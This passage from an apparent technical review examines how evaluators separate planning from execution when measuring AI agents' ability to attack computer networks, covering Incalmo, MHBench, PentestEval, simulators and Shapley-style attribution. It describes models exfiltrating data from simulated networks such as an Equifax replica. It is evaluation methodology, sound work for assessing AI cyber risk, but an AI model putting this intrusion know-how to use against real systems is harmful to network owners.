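The strongest models' lower percentage with guidance does not necessarily mean that guidance made them worse, because the two percentages count different things under different rules. Allowing three attempts makes a large difference by itself. If a model had a 42% chance of solving each challenge in a single attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would solve about 80% of them in three. The questions also require an exact answer, while a whole challenge requires only the flag, however the model gets it.

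The reduced budget probably accounts for much of the rest. Extended reasoning changed the scores of the two largest reference models by at most one question, which suggests that they did not lack thinking time. The records of another model, Kolibri-1, show how a step limit and a scaffold can produce failures that look like poor execution. Kolibri-1 left 117 of the 171 questions unanswered after five steps. The scaffold also treated the word "answer" in the model's commentary as a final answer, which closed 27 questions before the model had run any commands. Reading the same transcripts with a different rule raised Kolibri-1's score from 4 correct answers to 9.

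Opus 5.5's low score should be read with similar caution. Mayoral-Vilches has seen frontier models stop in the middle of authorised work because of their usage policies, and the score doesn't separate refusals from failed attempts. It also comes from a single run through the environments for 38 of the 40 tasks. The company measured all the figures itself, so an independent repeat would make the comparison with its competitors more reliable.

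Revealing each answer solves one problem with the 2024 test. A model that misses an early question still receives the information it needs for the next, so the mistake no longer spreads through the rest of the task. To find out what the guidance contributes, an evaluator would have to rerun the whole tasks with the same total number of steps, number of attempts and reasoning setting.

### Supplying the vulnerability when reconnaissance fails

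In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (June 2026), Yu and colleagues gave the agent the correct CVE identifier when it had failed to find it, and changed nothing else about the agent or its task. They used 70 web targets and counted an exploit as a success if it had the expected effect, such as opening a session on the server.

Two of the five agents, Hexstrike-AI and CyberStrikeAI, attempted all 70 targets. All five, running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, attempted a subset of 50. The paper's main finding from these tests is that agents exploit up to 90% of targets when they have accurate information about the vulnerability, but find only about 50% of the vulnerabilities by themselves.

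The 90% and 50% figures come from different conditions. The best agent reached 90% when it also had a knowledge base with templates of working attacks, while 50% is the approximate reconnaissance rate of all five agents without the knowledge base. The full results for the 50 shared targets look quite different.

| Agent | Reconnaissance, no knowledge base | Exploitation, no knowledge base | Reconnaissance, with it | Exploitation, with it |
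|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI | 54% | 66% | 90% | 90% |
| CyberStrikeAI | 58% | 58% | 86% | 80% |
| RedAmon | 56% | 58% | 86% | 74% |
| Decepticon | 48% | 48% | 88% | 70% |
| NeuroSploit | 52% | 54% | 84% | 62% |

Without the knowledge base, the agents identified 134 vulnerabilities in 250 attempts (54%) and exploited 142 (57%). Only Hexstrike-AI had a gap of more than two percentage points between the two rates. With the knowledge base, reconnaissance rose to 87% and exploitation to 75%, so exploitation became the weaker stage. On the full set of 70 targets without the knowledge base, Hexstrike-AI was better at exploitation, but CyberStrikeAI was slightly better at reconnaissance with both models it ran on. These comparisons under equal conditions do not support the claim that reconnaissance is the general bottleneck.

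The 51 cases in which an agent failed at reconnaissance but then exploited the target are much better evidence of hidden skill. They come from runs without the knowledge base. If all 51 belong to the 250 attempts above, the agents exploited 91 targets after identifying the vulnerability themselves and 51 more after receiving the identifier. An end-to-end test would have recorded only the 91, or 36%, so supplying the identifier raised the exploitation score by about 20 points, to 57%.

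The same counts also suggest that supplying the identifier did not fully substitute for finding the vulnerability. The agents exploited 68% of the targets whose vulnerability they had found themselves (91 of 134) but 44% of those for which they needed the identifier (51 of 116). Vulnerabilities that are hard to recognise may also be hard to exploit. Alternatively, an agent that finds a vulnerability itself may learn other useful things that the identifier does not include, such as the software version or the affected page. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could supply the identifier at the start of every run, including runs on targets whose vulnerability the agents normally find without help. If exploitation on those targets stayed near 68%, the difficulty of the targets would be the more likely explanation.

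The knowledge base helps with both planning and execution. Its templates reduce how much attack code an agent has to write, and Yu and colleagues credit it with helping agents match a target's software and version to known vulnerabilities. The 90% therefore measures what an agent can do with a named vulnerability and a set of worked examples. This is a realistic test for an attacker who has such a collection, but a poor measure of what the model can execute by itself.

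To test attacks on previously unknown vulnerabilities, Yu and colleagues propose giving the agent the affected page, the input field and the general type of weakness, but not the CVE identifier. The agent could then no longer look up a published attack by its number, but it would know exactly where to attack, which the old plan did not specify. An evaluator comparing the two plans should keep the knowledge base switched off for both, and should expect any change in the score to combine the effects of losing a reference to existing code and gaining a precise location.

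## Supplying reliable execution and testing planning

In an oracle-executor test, the evaluator gives the model an objective and a starting position but no plan. The model names an action, the executor carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model reaches the objective, gives up or runs out of turns. If the executor always succeeds when success is possible and never does more than the model asked, any failure must result from the model's choices.

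Both conditions are hard to meet at once. An executor needs some judgement to cope with an unfamiliar server, but each time it uses that judgement, it makes a decision the model should have made. Evaluators have used three kinds of executor, and each handles this problem differently.

| | Skilled person | Library of tested actions | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | Whatever the person passes back, raw or summarised | Structured results, such as a list of hosts found | An exact description of what the attacker knows so far |
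| Actions it can choose | Anything it can describe | The actions in the library, applied to hosts it names | The moves that the rules define |
| Vague instruction | The person asks, refuses or guesses | The program rejects it or fills the gap by a fixed rule | The simulator rejects it |
| Impossible instruction | The person tries it and returns the error | The action fails, or a check blocks it | The move has no effect, or the rules forbid it |
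| How to score planning | Goals reached, plus a review of the instructions | Goals reached, plus wasted actions | Goals reached, plus moves compared with the best possible play |
| Main risk | The person repairs a poor plan | The library makes some of the choices | The rules leave out things that a planner must handle |

### Setting the rules of the exchange

Before any model runs, the evaluator should write down the available actions, the details the model must supply with each, and the form of the reply. In the customer-database example, the executor in a concrete-task test would accept an instruction to log in to DB-2 with the account from WEB-7. If the model only gives an instruction to "get into the database", the executor should reply that the host and account are missing, without revealing what they are.

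If the model gives an impossible instruction, such as logging in to DB-2 with an account that has no rights there, the executor should try it and return the ordinary error. An explanation such as "this account only works on WEB-7" would give the model a fact that an attacker would have to work out.

A program can leak the same kind of fact when it checks whether an action is possible. *ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes an attack system that avoids this problem. Each of the 775 actions in its library lists preconditions, such as a privilege level or an open port. The system assumes that the target meets them until exploration shows otherwise, and only then rules the action out. When no action fits the current subgoal, the system returns the request to the planner, which can try another subgoal up to three times in a round. The planner therefore learns that a route is closed only when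 an attacker could have learned it. ZERO-APT's own executor is a language model, so the system as a whole is not an oracle-executor test.

One high-level action can replace dozens of commands, so a turn limit of 30 actions allows far more work than a limit of 30 commands. The evaluator can base the limit on the number of actions an expert needs, plus a fixed allowance for exploration, and report how many runs reached it.

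### A person who follows the model's instructions

PentestGPT is the best-known early system with a person in the loop. Deng, Liu and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and tested it on 13 practice machines, which they divided into 182 subtasks. The system kept a tree of tasks, chose the next one and wrote instructions for it, and a human tester carried them out and passed back the results. The models it used are long out of date, but researchers still use PentestGPT as a comparison.

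PentestGPT sometimes gives the tester a finished command and sometimes only a suggestion, such as looking for vulnerabilities on a web server. Running a finished command tests the model's planning and execution together, while acting on a suggestion tests only its planning, because the tester has to work out the rest. A single score for the whole session therefore mixes the two tests.

Suggestions also let an experienced tester repair a poor plan without anyone noticing, perhaps out of habit. Suppose the model's instruction is to look for weaknesses on WEB-7. A skilled tester picks a suitable tool, spots an outdated program in several pages of output and reports only that. The model then proposes using the flaw in that program. The record shows two sensible instructions and a success, although the tester found the weakness. Testers can also correct a wrong address, do an obvious preliminary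 step that the model omitted, or leave a misleading result out of a summary.

One remedy is to allow the tester no discretion. In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) ran only concrete commands from PentestGPT. If it gave none, they asked for one once, then ended the attempt if it still didn't provide one. PentestGPT, using GPT-4o, reached no goals in three attempts on each of ten networks. In one run, it found a web server and then advised only that the next step was to find vulnerabilities. That counts as a failure under this rule, although a skilled person could have acted on the advice.

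This rule prevents repairs, but the model then writes every command, as in Lovelace's tests, which makes the test end-to-end. Zheng and Zhu used PentestGPT similarly, with a tester who ran its commands and made no attack decisions. On five Windows scenarios with the weakest of their three simulated defenders, PentestGPT succeeded in 70 of 100 runs, and Claude Code, which ran its own commands, succeeded in 94. Both used Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Code could also consult the action library, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scaffolds, but having a person relay commands did not give PentestGPT an advantage over Claude Code.

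A true oracle-executor test needs a tester with discretion below the chosen level of detail and none above it. Several precautions make this easier to enforce:

- The tester should know how to carry out every action on the list but should not know the route through the range.
- Before acting, the tester writes down what the instruction means and which details they are adding. A second person later checks that the model was not supposed to supply those details.
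- The tester returns raw output, or fills in the same short form after every action. Free summaries can contain hints.
- For a sample of instructions, two testers independently write down what they would do. If they choose different targets or methods, the instruction was too vague for the level of the test.

People are slow and expensive, which limits the number of runs. Singer and colleagues gave PentestGPT three attempts per network, compared with five for the automated systems, partly because of the manual work. With so few runs, one repaired plan can change the result for a whole network.

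### Incalmo's five tasks

Singer and colleagues built an executor in software because a program applies the same rule every time. Their system, Incalmo, lets the model request five tasks: scan a network, move to another host, gain higher privileges on a host, search a host for information, and copy data out. The model writes short programs that request these tasks or retrieve the information the system has so far. For example, a program can look up every known external network and scan each in turn.

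A separate program, called a task agent, carries out each kind of task. The movement agent looks up the weaknesses already found on the target, searches a library for a matching attack and runs it. The search agent checks the places where passwords and important files are usually stored. In the main experiments these agents contain no language model, so they don't write the occasional malformed command that a language model might.

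In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 attacked a network that imitated the one at Equifax, a credit-reporting company that lost the personal data of millions of people in a 2017 breach. Sonnet 4 scanned the outside of the network, found two vulnerable web servers and took over one of them, which was a dead end. It then took over the other, searched it and found credentials for the databases, which it used to reach them and copy out their data. The planning left to Sonnet 4 was to decide where to scan, recognise the dead end and see what the credentials were for.

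Singer and colleagues also built the test networks, a collection called MHBench. The current version has 40 networks, each with 22 to 50 hosts and no active defenders. The researchers designed ten by hand and generated the other thirty with a program that assigns connections, weaknesses and targets at random. Each network has between 2 and 48 critical assets, which are data files to copy or hosts to control.

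The researchers compared Incalmo with the best earlier system they had tested, which gives the model an expert's prompt and an ordinary command line. Both systems used Sonnet 4 and had five attempts of up to 75 minutes each on every network.

| Result | Networks with Incalmo | Networks with a command line |
|---|---|---|
| At least one asset in at least one attempt | 37 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| At least one asset in every attempt | 28 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
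| At least half the assets, all attempts combined | 21 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Every asset, all attempts combined | 9 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The headline figure of 37 uses the most lenient of these measures. A network counts as a success even if the model took only one of 48 files in one of five attempts. That may be enough for an attacker who wants a single password database, but a planning test should also report the stricter measures, because planning well includes continuing until the objective is complete.

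Earlier reports of this work gave different figures. In June 2025, Anthropic published a summary covering ten networks and six models. It reported that models with Incalmo fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four others, while the best result without Incalmo was a single file from one network. In a later version of the paper, which included newer models, the best result without Incalmo rose to 11 of 25 files, still from one network. The current version has four times as many networks and no longer uses the labels "full" and "partial", so its 37 successes are not comparable with the five full compromises reported earlier.

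The remaining failures are better evidence about planning than the successes are. The executor did what the model asked in each case, so these failures look like planning errors. In all three networks where Incalmo never obtained an asset, the attacker had to scan once from outside and again from a machine already under its control, because the second scan shows hosts that the first cannot reach. The model did not seem to understand this. In other networks it took one asset and stopped, although a query to Incalmo would have shown further routes. In one run the older Claude Haiku 3.5 took over all 15 web servers twice, which wasted 35 minutes.

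### What Incalmo adds besides execution

Three services support the task agents, and two of them also help the model plan. The environment-state service records every host, weakness and credential found so far, and the model can query this record. The attack-graph service uses the record to identify which hosts the attacker could reach next and by what route, and it can recommend the next step. The third service supports only execution, by keeping the connections to captured machines working.

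The task agents also make choices that a planner might make. An agent selects the attack when it is instructed to move to a host, and it finds the route when it is instructed to copy data out. In the Equifax run, it copied the files from a database to a web server and downloaded them from there. A model working from a command line would have to determine that the database has no direct connection to the outside.

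The list of five tasks itself gives the model a hint about what to do. Singer and colleagues judged that 47% to 90% of the commands that models issued from a command line on the Equifax network and one other were irrelevant to any working attack, depending on the model and network. These included guessing passwords at random and attacking services with no weakness. Of the relevant tasks, 6% to 41% contained an implementation error. With Incalmo, a model has far fewer opportunities to choose an irrelevant action, since every item on the menu is a normal stage of an intrusion. Some of the improvement therefore comes from limiting the model to a short list of good choices.

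Incalmo also reduces how much text the model has to keep in its context. In one command-line run, Sonnet 4 issued 108 commands and accumulated about 54,000 tokens (word fragments) of text, and one command returned more than 30,000 characters of file names. Incalmo stores such details outside the conversation. If memory counts as a separate component, Incalmo supplies part of it.

Singer and colleagues tested these contributions by removing or replacing parts of Incalmo. The first three rows of the table cover ten networks and ten models, and the last two cover Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three networks.

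| Version | What the planner works with | Networks where it obtained an asset |
|---|---|---|
| Full Incalmo | Five tasks and both information services | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| No services for the planner | Five tasks only | 1 to 5 fewer than full Incalmo |
| No high-level tasks | 19 low-level actions and both services | 0 of 10 with every model |
| A model in place of all five task agents | Five tasks and both services | 0 of 3 |
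| A model in place of the movement agent only | Five tasks and both services | 3 of 3 |

The second row shows that the services help the planner. It probably understates how much, because the task agents in that version still used the services, so the movement agent could still look up a route.

The third row is the most useful for anyone designing a planning test. The 19 low-level actions, such as reading a file or using a particular known flaw, mirror the ones that Incalmo's own agents use. The planner did not have to write any of them, yet no model obtained any assets. This was also an oracle-executor test, but it left more of the detail to the planner. The same models on the same networks score 6 to 9 out of 10 with higher-level actions and zero with these, so a claim that a model "can plan an intrusion" means little unless it lists the actions the model was given.

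The last two rows keep the planner and vary the executor. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the commands for all five tasks, the system never succeeded. When it wrote them only for the movement task, the system obtained assets on all three networks. Each model-based agent had at most ten exchanges per task, so some runs might have succeeded with a higher limit. Singer and colleagues found promise in every model-based agent except the one that searches a host for information, which may be one reason the full replacement failed.

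Action libraries pose a similar problem. When Zheng and Zhu removed the library from ZERO-APT, its success rate fell from 79% to 48%. The library supplies command templates, which help execution, but it also filters out actions whose preconditions fail, which helps planning. The 31-point drop therefore combines both effects.

The choice of model made little difference with Incalmo. All ten models, from small, cheap ones such as GPT-4o mini to larger ones such as Sonnet 4, obtained an asset on between six and nine of the ten networks. The small models may plan almost as well as the large ones, or the menu of allowed actions may have made planning easy. Adding two planners that contain no model would help test this. One would pick allowed actions at random, and the other would follow a fixed routine of scanning, attacking and searching everything. If the fixed routine also obtained an asset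 on eight networks, a model's score of eight would show very little about its judgement.

### Models that no longer need the toolkit

Incalmo's first results suggested that models could already plan but lacked the skill to execute. Anthropic tested this again with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main finding was that the model succeeds on a minority of the networks without the custom toolkit (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*). On the Equifax network, it could copy out all the simulated personal data with only a command line and standard open-source tools.

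In a comparison published with the update, Anthropic sets three runs on that network side by side:

| Stage | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, command line | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Incalmo | Claude Sonnet 4.5, command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Searched its own machine and gave up | Scanned the network in seconds | Scanned the target in about two minutes |
| Finding the weakness | Not reached | Toolkit supplied it | Recognised the software and recalled its known flaw |
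| Getting in | Not reached | Toolkit did it | Wrote a working attack |
| Taking data | Not reached | All 48 database files | At least 2 database files |

Anthropic concludes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet already had the strategic reasoning and lacked the technical knowledge. The middle column supports this, since the model chose a sensible sequence of tasks once software handled the details. But the first column shows a planning failure. The model never tried to scan the target network, decided that its environment was too restricted and stopped before it needed any difficult technique. Incalmo's instructions listed network scanning among the things it could do. An evaluator could separate the effect of that list from the effect of the software by giving the model a command line and a plain description of the five tasks. If the model then scanned the network, the list would explain at least part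 of the improvement.

Sonnet 4.5 seems to have improved at both planning and execution, since it followed a sensible order without a menu and wrote the attack itself. The improvement is incomplete, because it succeeded in only 2 of 5 attempts on the Equifax network and made no meaningful progress without the toolkit on 5 of the 9 networks tested. Much of its success on the Equifax network came from knowing about one famous flaw from 2017, and other networks require different knowledge.

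The update weakens a prediction in an earlier version of Singer and colleagues' paper that new model releases would not fundamentally change the failure of models without Incalmo. On the Equifax network, the command-line system with Sonnet 4 obtained a single file, but its successor took everything in some attempts. Later models have gone much further on other ranges. CyberScoop reports that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

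A toolkit result soon becomes outdated as a description of what models lack, but evaluators can still use it as an early warning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Incalmo took all 48 files long before any Claude model could do so alone, so the planning test identified a network that models could compromise on their own once their execution improved. The five networks where Sonnet 4.5 still needs the toolkit may warrant the same warning.

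### Simulators

A simulator represents the network as data instead of using real machines, and it applies a rule to each of the attacker's moves. If the attacker knows about a vulnerable service and chooses to exploit it, the simulator marks that host as captured without running any commands, so command errors cannot occur.

Work on this approach with language models starts with *Out of the Cage* (2023), in which Rigaki, Lukáš and colleagues used two simulators. They built the first, NetSecGame, themselves. Its five moves are scanning a network, finding the services on a host, exploiting a service, finding data and copying data out. The model receives a written list of the known networks, hosts, services and data, and of the hosts it controls. The second, Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, simulates a network of machines with planted weaknesses. The attacker can exploit a flaw on a machine it controls,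 attack another machine or connect with a stolen credential.

The models had no training in either game. In most scenarios they matched or beat agents that had learned by playing thousands of rounds, and the best models performed about as well as human players. This was early evidence that general-purpose models could choose a sensible order of attack steps. In the later Incalmo result, models given a similar menu also planned well.

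*Hackphyr* (2024) describes a small model that Rigaki and colleagues later trained for NetSecGame. It has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and performed comparably to GPT-4, a much larger model. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a planner that is less expensive to run, but it also suggests that a simulator with five moves requires little of a large model's knowledge. To compare today's strongest models, an evaluator needs a larger set of moves and more misleading routes.

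*OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from MITRE, the non-profit organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue, with three kinds of test. One makes the model an attacker in a simulated network called CyberLayer, where models from the Llama and Mixtral families improved on their predecessors. Another asks multiple-choice questions about attack methods, and DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 90% correctly. Answering questions and choosing a sequence of moves are different skills, so this high score is weak evidence of how well the model would plan an attack in the simulator.

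Singer and colleagues treat OCCULT's network test as a preliminary case study and compare it with their version of Incalmo that has 19 low-level actions, in which every model failed. The networks, models and actions all differ, so the comparison does not show that the simulator was too easy. It does give a reason to run the same planner, with the same list of actions, on a simulated and a real copy of one network before relying on the simulator's score.

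A simulator is especially useful because it lets the evaluator compute how well a perfect planner would do. For a fair comparison, that planner must start with the same information as the model being tested. In the earlier example, one of the company's twelve servers runs the outdated program. Someone who knows which one needs three moves: check that server, use the flaw and open the database. Without that information, a planner must check the servers one by one, which takes 6.5 checks on average. The two remaining moves bring the best possible average to 8.5. A model that averages 9 moves is therefore close to perfect, although it would look three times slower than necessary if it were compared with someone who already knew the right server.

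Some simulators give moves a chance of failing to make the game more realistic. For an oracle-executor test, the evaluator should turn off these random failures or report them separately, since they don't reflect the quality of the planning. The rules should still allow foolish moves, because a simulator that offers only helpful ones does part of the planning itself.

### Calibrating the executor

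All three kinds of executor can fail, and the evaluator will attribute those failures to the planner unless they measure how often they occur. Before testing any model, the evaluator writes out an expert's complete plan in the same actions that the model may use and runs it through the executor. This is the environment check from the fourth row of the earlier table, with the actual executor in place. The evaluator reports the share of complete runs that fail and, for each kind of action, the number of attempts and failures.

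The failure rate per action matters because even a low rate makes a long plan likely to fail. MHBench networks need between 5 and 104 tasks. If each task has a 1% chance of failing, independently and with no retries, an expert plan of 5 tasks succeeds in 95% of runs, but one of 104 tasks succeeds in only 35%. One retry per task would raise the longer plan's success rate to 99%, provided that the second try is as likely to work as the first. But a failed attack can crash the target, and then a retry is useless until someone restores it.

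The number of runs limits what the check can establish. Twenty runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Sixty clean runs reduce that limit to about 5%. If the executor gives identical results every time, repetition adds nothing, and the evaluator should vary the starting conditions instead. *COHORT* (2026), a system for strengthening networks against attack, uses an executor that replays scripted attacks with MITRE's Caldera software and always gives the same result for a given scenario and network state. Any variation between its repeated runs therefore comes from the language model.

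MHBench includes a program that confirms every network has a valid path to each goal. This checks the range but not the task agents, which might still fail to follow that path. Incalmo obtained every asset in nine networks, which provides some reassurance because the agents must have carried out all the necessary steps there at least once. For the three networks without a success, running an expert plan that includes the second, internal scan would show whether the planner caused the failures. Anthropic warns that some of Incalmo's tools were built with these scenarios in mind, so an executor that passes on one set of networks needs a new check on any other.

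Evaluators also need to sort failed actions by cause. Zheng and Zhu count every command that returns an error as a broken precondition, reasoning that Claude Opus 4.7 makes almost no syntax errors. This assumption may be nearly true for their scenarios, but it attributes to the planner any fault in the network connection or the target. Rerunning a sample of the failed actions from the same state, with an expert watching, would show how often the assumption holds.

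An executor can also be too capable, and an expert plan will not reveal this, so the evaluator should also run some broken plans. One version of the database plan could omit the step that obtains the account, and another could name the wrong server. Both should fail. If the executor opens the database anyway, because a tester fixed the mistake or a movement agent found its own route, the executor is supplying part of the plan. With human testers, the evaluator can mix broken instructions with the model's real ones so that the testers do not know which are checks.

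The evaluator should publish both results beside the planning score. For example, a report might list 60 successes in 100 runs for the model, 97 in 100 for the expert plan and 1 in 100 for the broken plans. If the expert plan had succeeded in only 70, the executor could have caused almost all of the model's 40 failures. Dividing 60 by 70 would not reliably correct for this, because a model that explores takes more actions than an expert, which gives the executor more chances to fail. It is better to repair the executor and rerun the test.

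## Replacing one stage at a time and dividing the gap

The two oracle test scores alone do not show how much of the end-to-end shortfall comes from planning and how much from execution, because a correct plan helps little if the model cannot carry it out. The same problem arises when an evaluator divides the work into more than two stages and supplies the correct output of one stage at a time (ground-truth substitution).

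### PentestEval's six stages

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides an attack on a website into six stages and contains 346 tasks on 12 deliberately vulnerable systems. Three penetration testers attacked each system independently. A panel of five then reviewed and reran their solutions and merged them into one set of correct answers for each stage. The table uses the 2026 revision of the benchmark.

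| Stage | What happens | What the score measures | Average of nine models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information collection | Fixed scanning tools describe the target | Not scored | – | – |
| Weakness gathering | The model lists weaknesses the target might have | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Weakness filtering | It removes those that do not apply | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.55 | 0.65 |
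| Attack decision-making | It ranks what to try next | Agreement with the experts' ranking | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Exploit generation | It writes the attack | Share of attacks that have the intended effect | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Exploit revision | It corrects an attack that produced an error | Share that then run without errors | About 0.6 | 0.58 |

For these scores, each model received the experts' output from the previous stage, so its errors in one stage could not carry over into the next. All nine models date from August 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably score higher.

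The average attack-decision score of 0.25 is almost the same as the 0.245 that Yang and colleagues obtained without a model, by ranking weaknesses according to their standard severity scores. That ranking does not account for the target or what the attacker has already gained. In the transcripts, models tended to judge each weakness separately and overlook that one had to come before another. Telling the models the correct goal of each step raised the average to 0.50, while asking them to reason step by step raised it only to 0.31.

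### Supplying correct outputs in turn

To see how much each stage mattered to the whole attack, Yang and colleagues connected the stages into a pipeline and ran it with GPT-4o. They ran each set-up three times on each of the 12 systems, for a total of 36 runs per set-up, and counted a run as successful if it reached the last step of the experts' attack. The run counts below are calculated from the published rates.

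| What the experts supplied | Successful runs out of 36 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 0.31 |
| Weakness list | 18 | 0.50 |
| Weakness list and filtered list | 19 | 0.53 |
| Both lists and the attack decisions | 24 | 0.67 |

Each substitution is kept when the next is made, so no row shows what correct attack decisions would add by themselves. Yang and colleagues call attack decision-making a major bottleneck and cite the rise from 0.31 to 0.67, but that rise also includes the effect of the two lists. The weakness list added seven successful runs, the filtered list added one, and the attack decisions added five.

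With 36 runs per set-up, the margin of error on a difference is roughly eight runs either way. The total rise of 13 runs exceeds that margin, but no individual step does. The paper's counts also conflict with its reported success rates. According to the text, the pipeline with the weakness list succeeded in all three runs on five systems and in one or two runs on five more. That is at least 20 successes, a rate of at least 0.56 rather than the reported 0.50. The counts for the other two substitutions likewise imply rates of at least 0.58 and 0.72.

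A correct weakness list also helps with execution, because each entry includes a sample attack that the model can draw on when writing its own. Some of the rise to 0.50 may therefore not come from better planning. The last row is in effect an oracle-planner test with a very detailed plan, since the model receives the weakness to use, the aim and a sample attack. The scenario designers had already confirmed that every attack worked, so the 12 remaining failures are probably failures of execution.

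Once the experts have named the weakness to attack, the lists GPT-4o compiled earlier no longer matter. In a pipeline like this one, supplying a late stage's output therefore replaces the earlier stages too. To test attack decisions alone, an expert would have to rank whatever weaknesses the model had found, including the wrong ones.

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, ran this kind of test on a system that captions photographs. One component listed the objects and activities in the picture, another wrote possible captions, and the last chose the best one. Online workers corrected what each component had produced.

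| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| List of objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Caption writing | 59.3% |
| Choice of caption | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The designers had expected the list of captions to matter more than the choice from it. The workers could choose only from the system's ten best captions, and for about a fifth of the pictures none of the ten was satisfactory.

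Some corrections made captions worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the system had wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed the computer from the list, the caption writer, which treated a bear in glasses as unlikely, produced a caption about a person. An intrusion agent could also do worse with a correct list it cannot use, so an evaluator should count the runs that fail because of a substitution as well as those that succeed because of it.

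### When a substitution changes nothing

The filtered list added only one success in PentestEval, possibly because GPT-4o made such poor attack decisions that a better list could not help. The small gain therefore does not show that GPT-4o was already good at filtering.

In *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, Alzahrani (2026) recommends recording a result like this as unresolved. The example is an investment program with no language model, tested in a simulated market. Its detector was bad at recognising crises, but supplying the true state of the market made no detectable difference. The next component preserved only 29% of the difference in average returns between good markets and crises, so it could have hidden the benefit of a better detector. Results improved only when Alzahrani bypassed that component.

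Penetration-testing agents may show the same effect. Deng and colleagues found that better tools raised an agent's score on web challenges from 54 to 68 but didn't help on GOAD, a practice company network, where the agent captured two machines with or without them. They explain that success on GOAD depends on planning. If so, the tools might still help there once the agent plans better, but only a test with both improvements could show it.

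### Why stage scores do not multiply

Multiplying the stage scores underestimates GPT-4o's end-to-end success. The four scores from gathering to exploit generation give 0.39 × 0.65 × 0.27 × 0.27, or about 0.02. At that rate, the pipeline would have succeeded less than once in 36 runs, but it succeeded 11 times.

The calculation treats every score as a probability of success, but the first three scores are not probabilities of success. The overlap score divides the number of weaknesses on both lists by the number on at least one. Suppose the experts list ten weaknesses and the model lists 20, including eight of the experts' ten. The overlap is 8 out of 22, or 0.36, although the attack may need only one of those eight. Another model could list nine of the ten and nothing else, score 0.9, and fail because it missed the one the attack needed. GPT-4o's list for one PentestEval system had an overlap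 of 0.05, yet the pipeline succeeded there in all three runs. It had updated its list with a weakness found during the attack.

The attack-decision score has a similar problem. It multiplies the correlation between the model's ranking and the experts' by the overlap between their top choices. On one system, the experts ranked three weaknesses as tied for first, while Alibaba's Qwen-Plus ranked only one of those three first. The rankings correlated almost perfectly, at 0.976, but the top choices overlapped by one third, so the score was 0.325. An attacker following the model's ranking would still have started with one of the experts' preferred options.

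Exploit generation does have a success rate, but only for a single attempt. The pipeline tries every weakness the model has selected and allows up to five revisions of each attack. If each attempt had an independent 27% chance of working, at least one of three would succeed 61% of the time. Even genuine success rates can be multiplied across stages only if each is measured in the situations that the previous stages produce.

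### Four combinations and two orders

A better approach is to compare complete runs of the four combinations described earlier. Suppose an invented model has these success rates on one range:

| | Model executes | Execution supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Model plans | 20% | 40% |
| Plan supplied | 50% | 100% |

The same four results can make either planning or execution look like the main problem, depending on which stage the evaluator replaces first. The total gap is 80 percentage points. If the evaluator supplies the plan first, success rises from 20% to 50%, so planning appears to account for 30 points and execution for the other 50. If the evaluator supplies execution first, success rises from 20% to 40%, and the plan then adds 60 points.

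The disagreement comes from runs in which the model would have failed at both planning and execution. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 20 succeed, 30 have only a planning fault, 20 have only an execution fault and 30 have both. A run with both faults still fails if only one is corrected, so whichever kind of help is added second gets the credit for all 30 of those runs.

Averaging the two orders splits the 30 points that depend on the order equally between planning and execution. Planning gets (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 points and execution gets (20 + 50) / 2 = 35, which add up to 80. This average over all orders, for any number of parts, is called the Shapley value. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026) describes it as a component's average marginal contribution. Each added part doubles the number of set-ups to test, so three parts need eight and four need 16. Alzahrani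 ran all eight for three outputs of one component in the investment program. Correcting two of them together recovered about as much as correcting all three, and more than correcting any one alone.

The average is a fair way to divide the gap, but it does not predict the effect of a particular improvement. If a developer perfects the invented model's planning and changes nothing else, success rises by 30 points, less than the average of 45. For an attacker who already has reliable tools, the same improvement raises success by 60 points. A report should therefore give all four rates next to the averages.

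Estimating the averages also takes many runs. The difference between the planning and execution averages always equals the difference between the two single-oracle scores, which is 10 points in the example (50% and 40%). With 100 runs in each set-up, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points, so the evaluator could not be confident that planning was the larger problem. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 190 runs per set-up.

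PentestEval has no condition in which the model plans and execution is supplied. Yang and colleagues explain that they did not supply correct exploits because a correct exploit amounts to a successful attack. But a working exploit completes the attack only if the model has chosen the right weakness, so this condition would have tested the model's choices.

Their results for PentestGPT, which also ran on GPT-4o, come close to supplying the missing figure. PentestGPT succeeded in 39% of runs when security experts carried out its suggestions and in 31% when an execution agent did. The pipeline also scored 31% with no help. But the 39% is not a reliable substitute for the missing figure, because PentestGPT plans differently from the pipeline, its human operators may have repaired vague suggestions, and the difference between 39% and 31% is only three runs.

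### Swapping in a stronger model

Oracles take a lot of expert work to build. It takes less work to give one role a stronger or weaker model and leave the other role's model unchanged. Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025) did this in *D-CIPHER* with an agent in which a planner hands tasks to a series of executors. They tested it on 200 capture-the-flag challenges with models that are now old.

| Planner | Solved with the same model as executor | Solved with a weaker executor |
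|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 13.0% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
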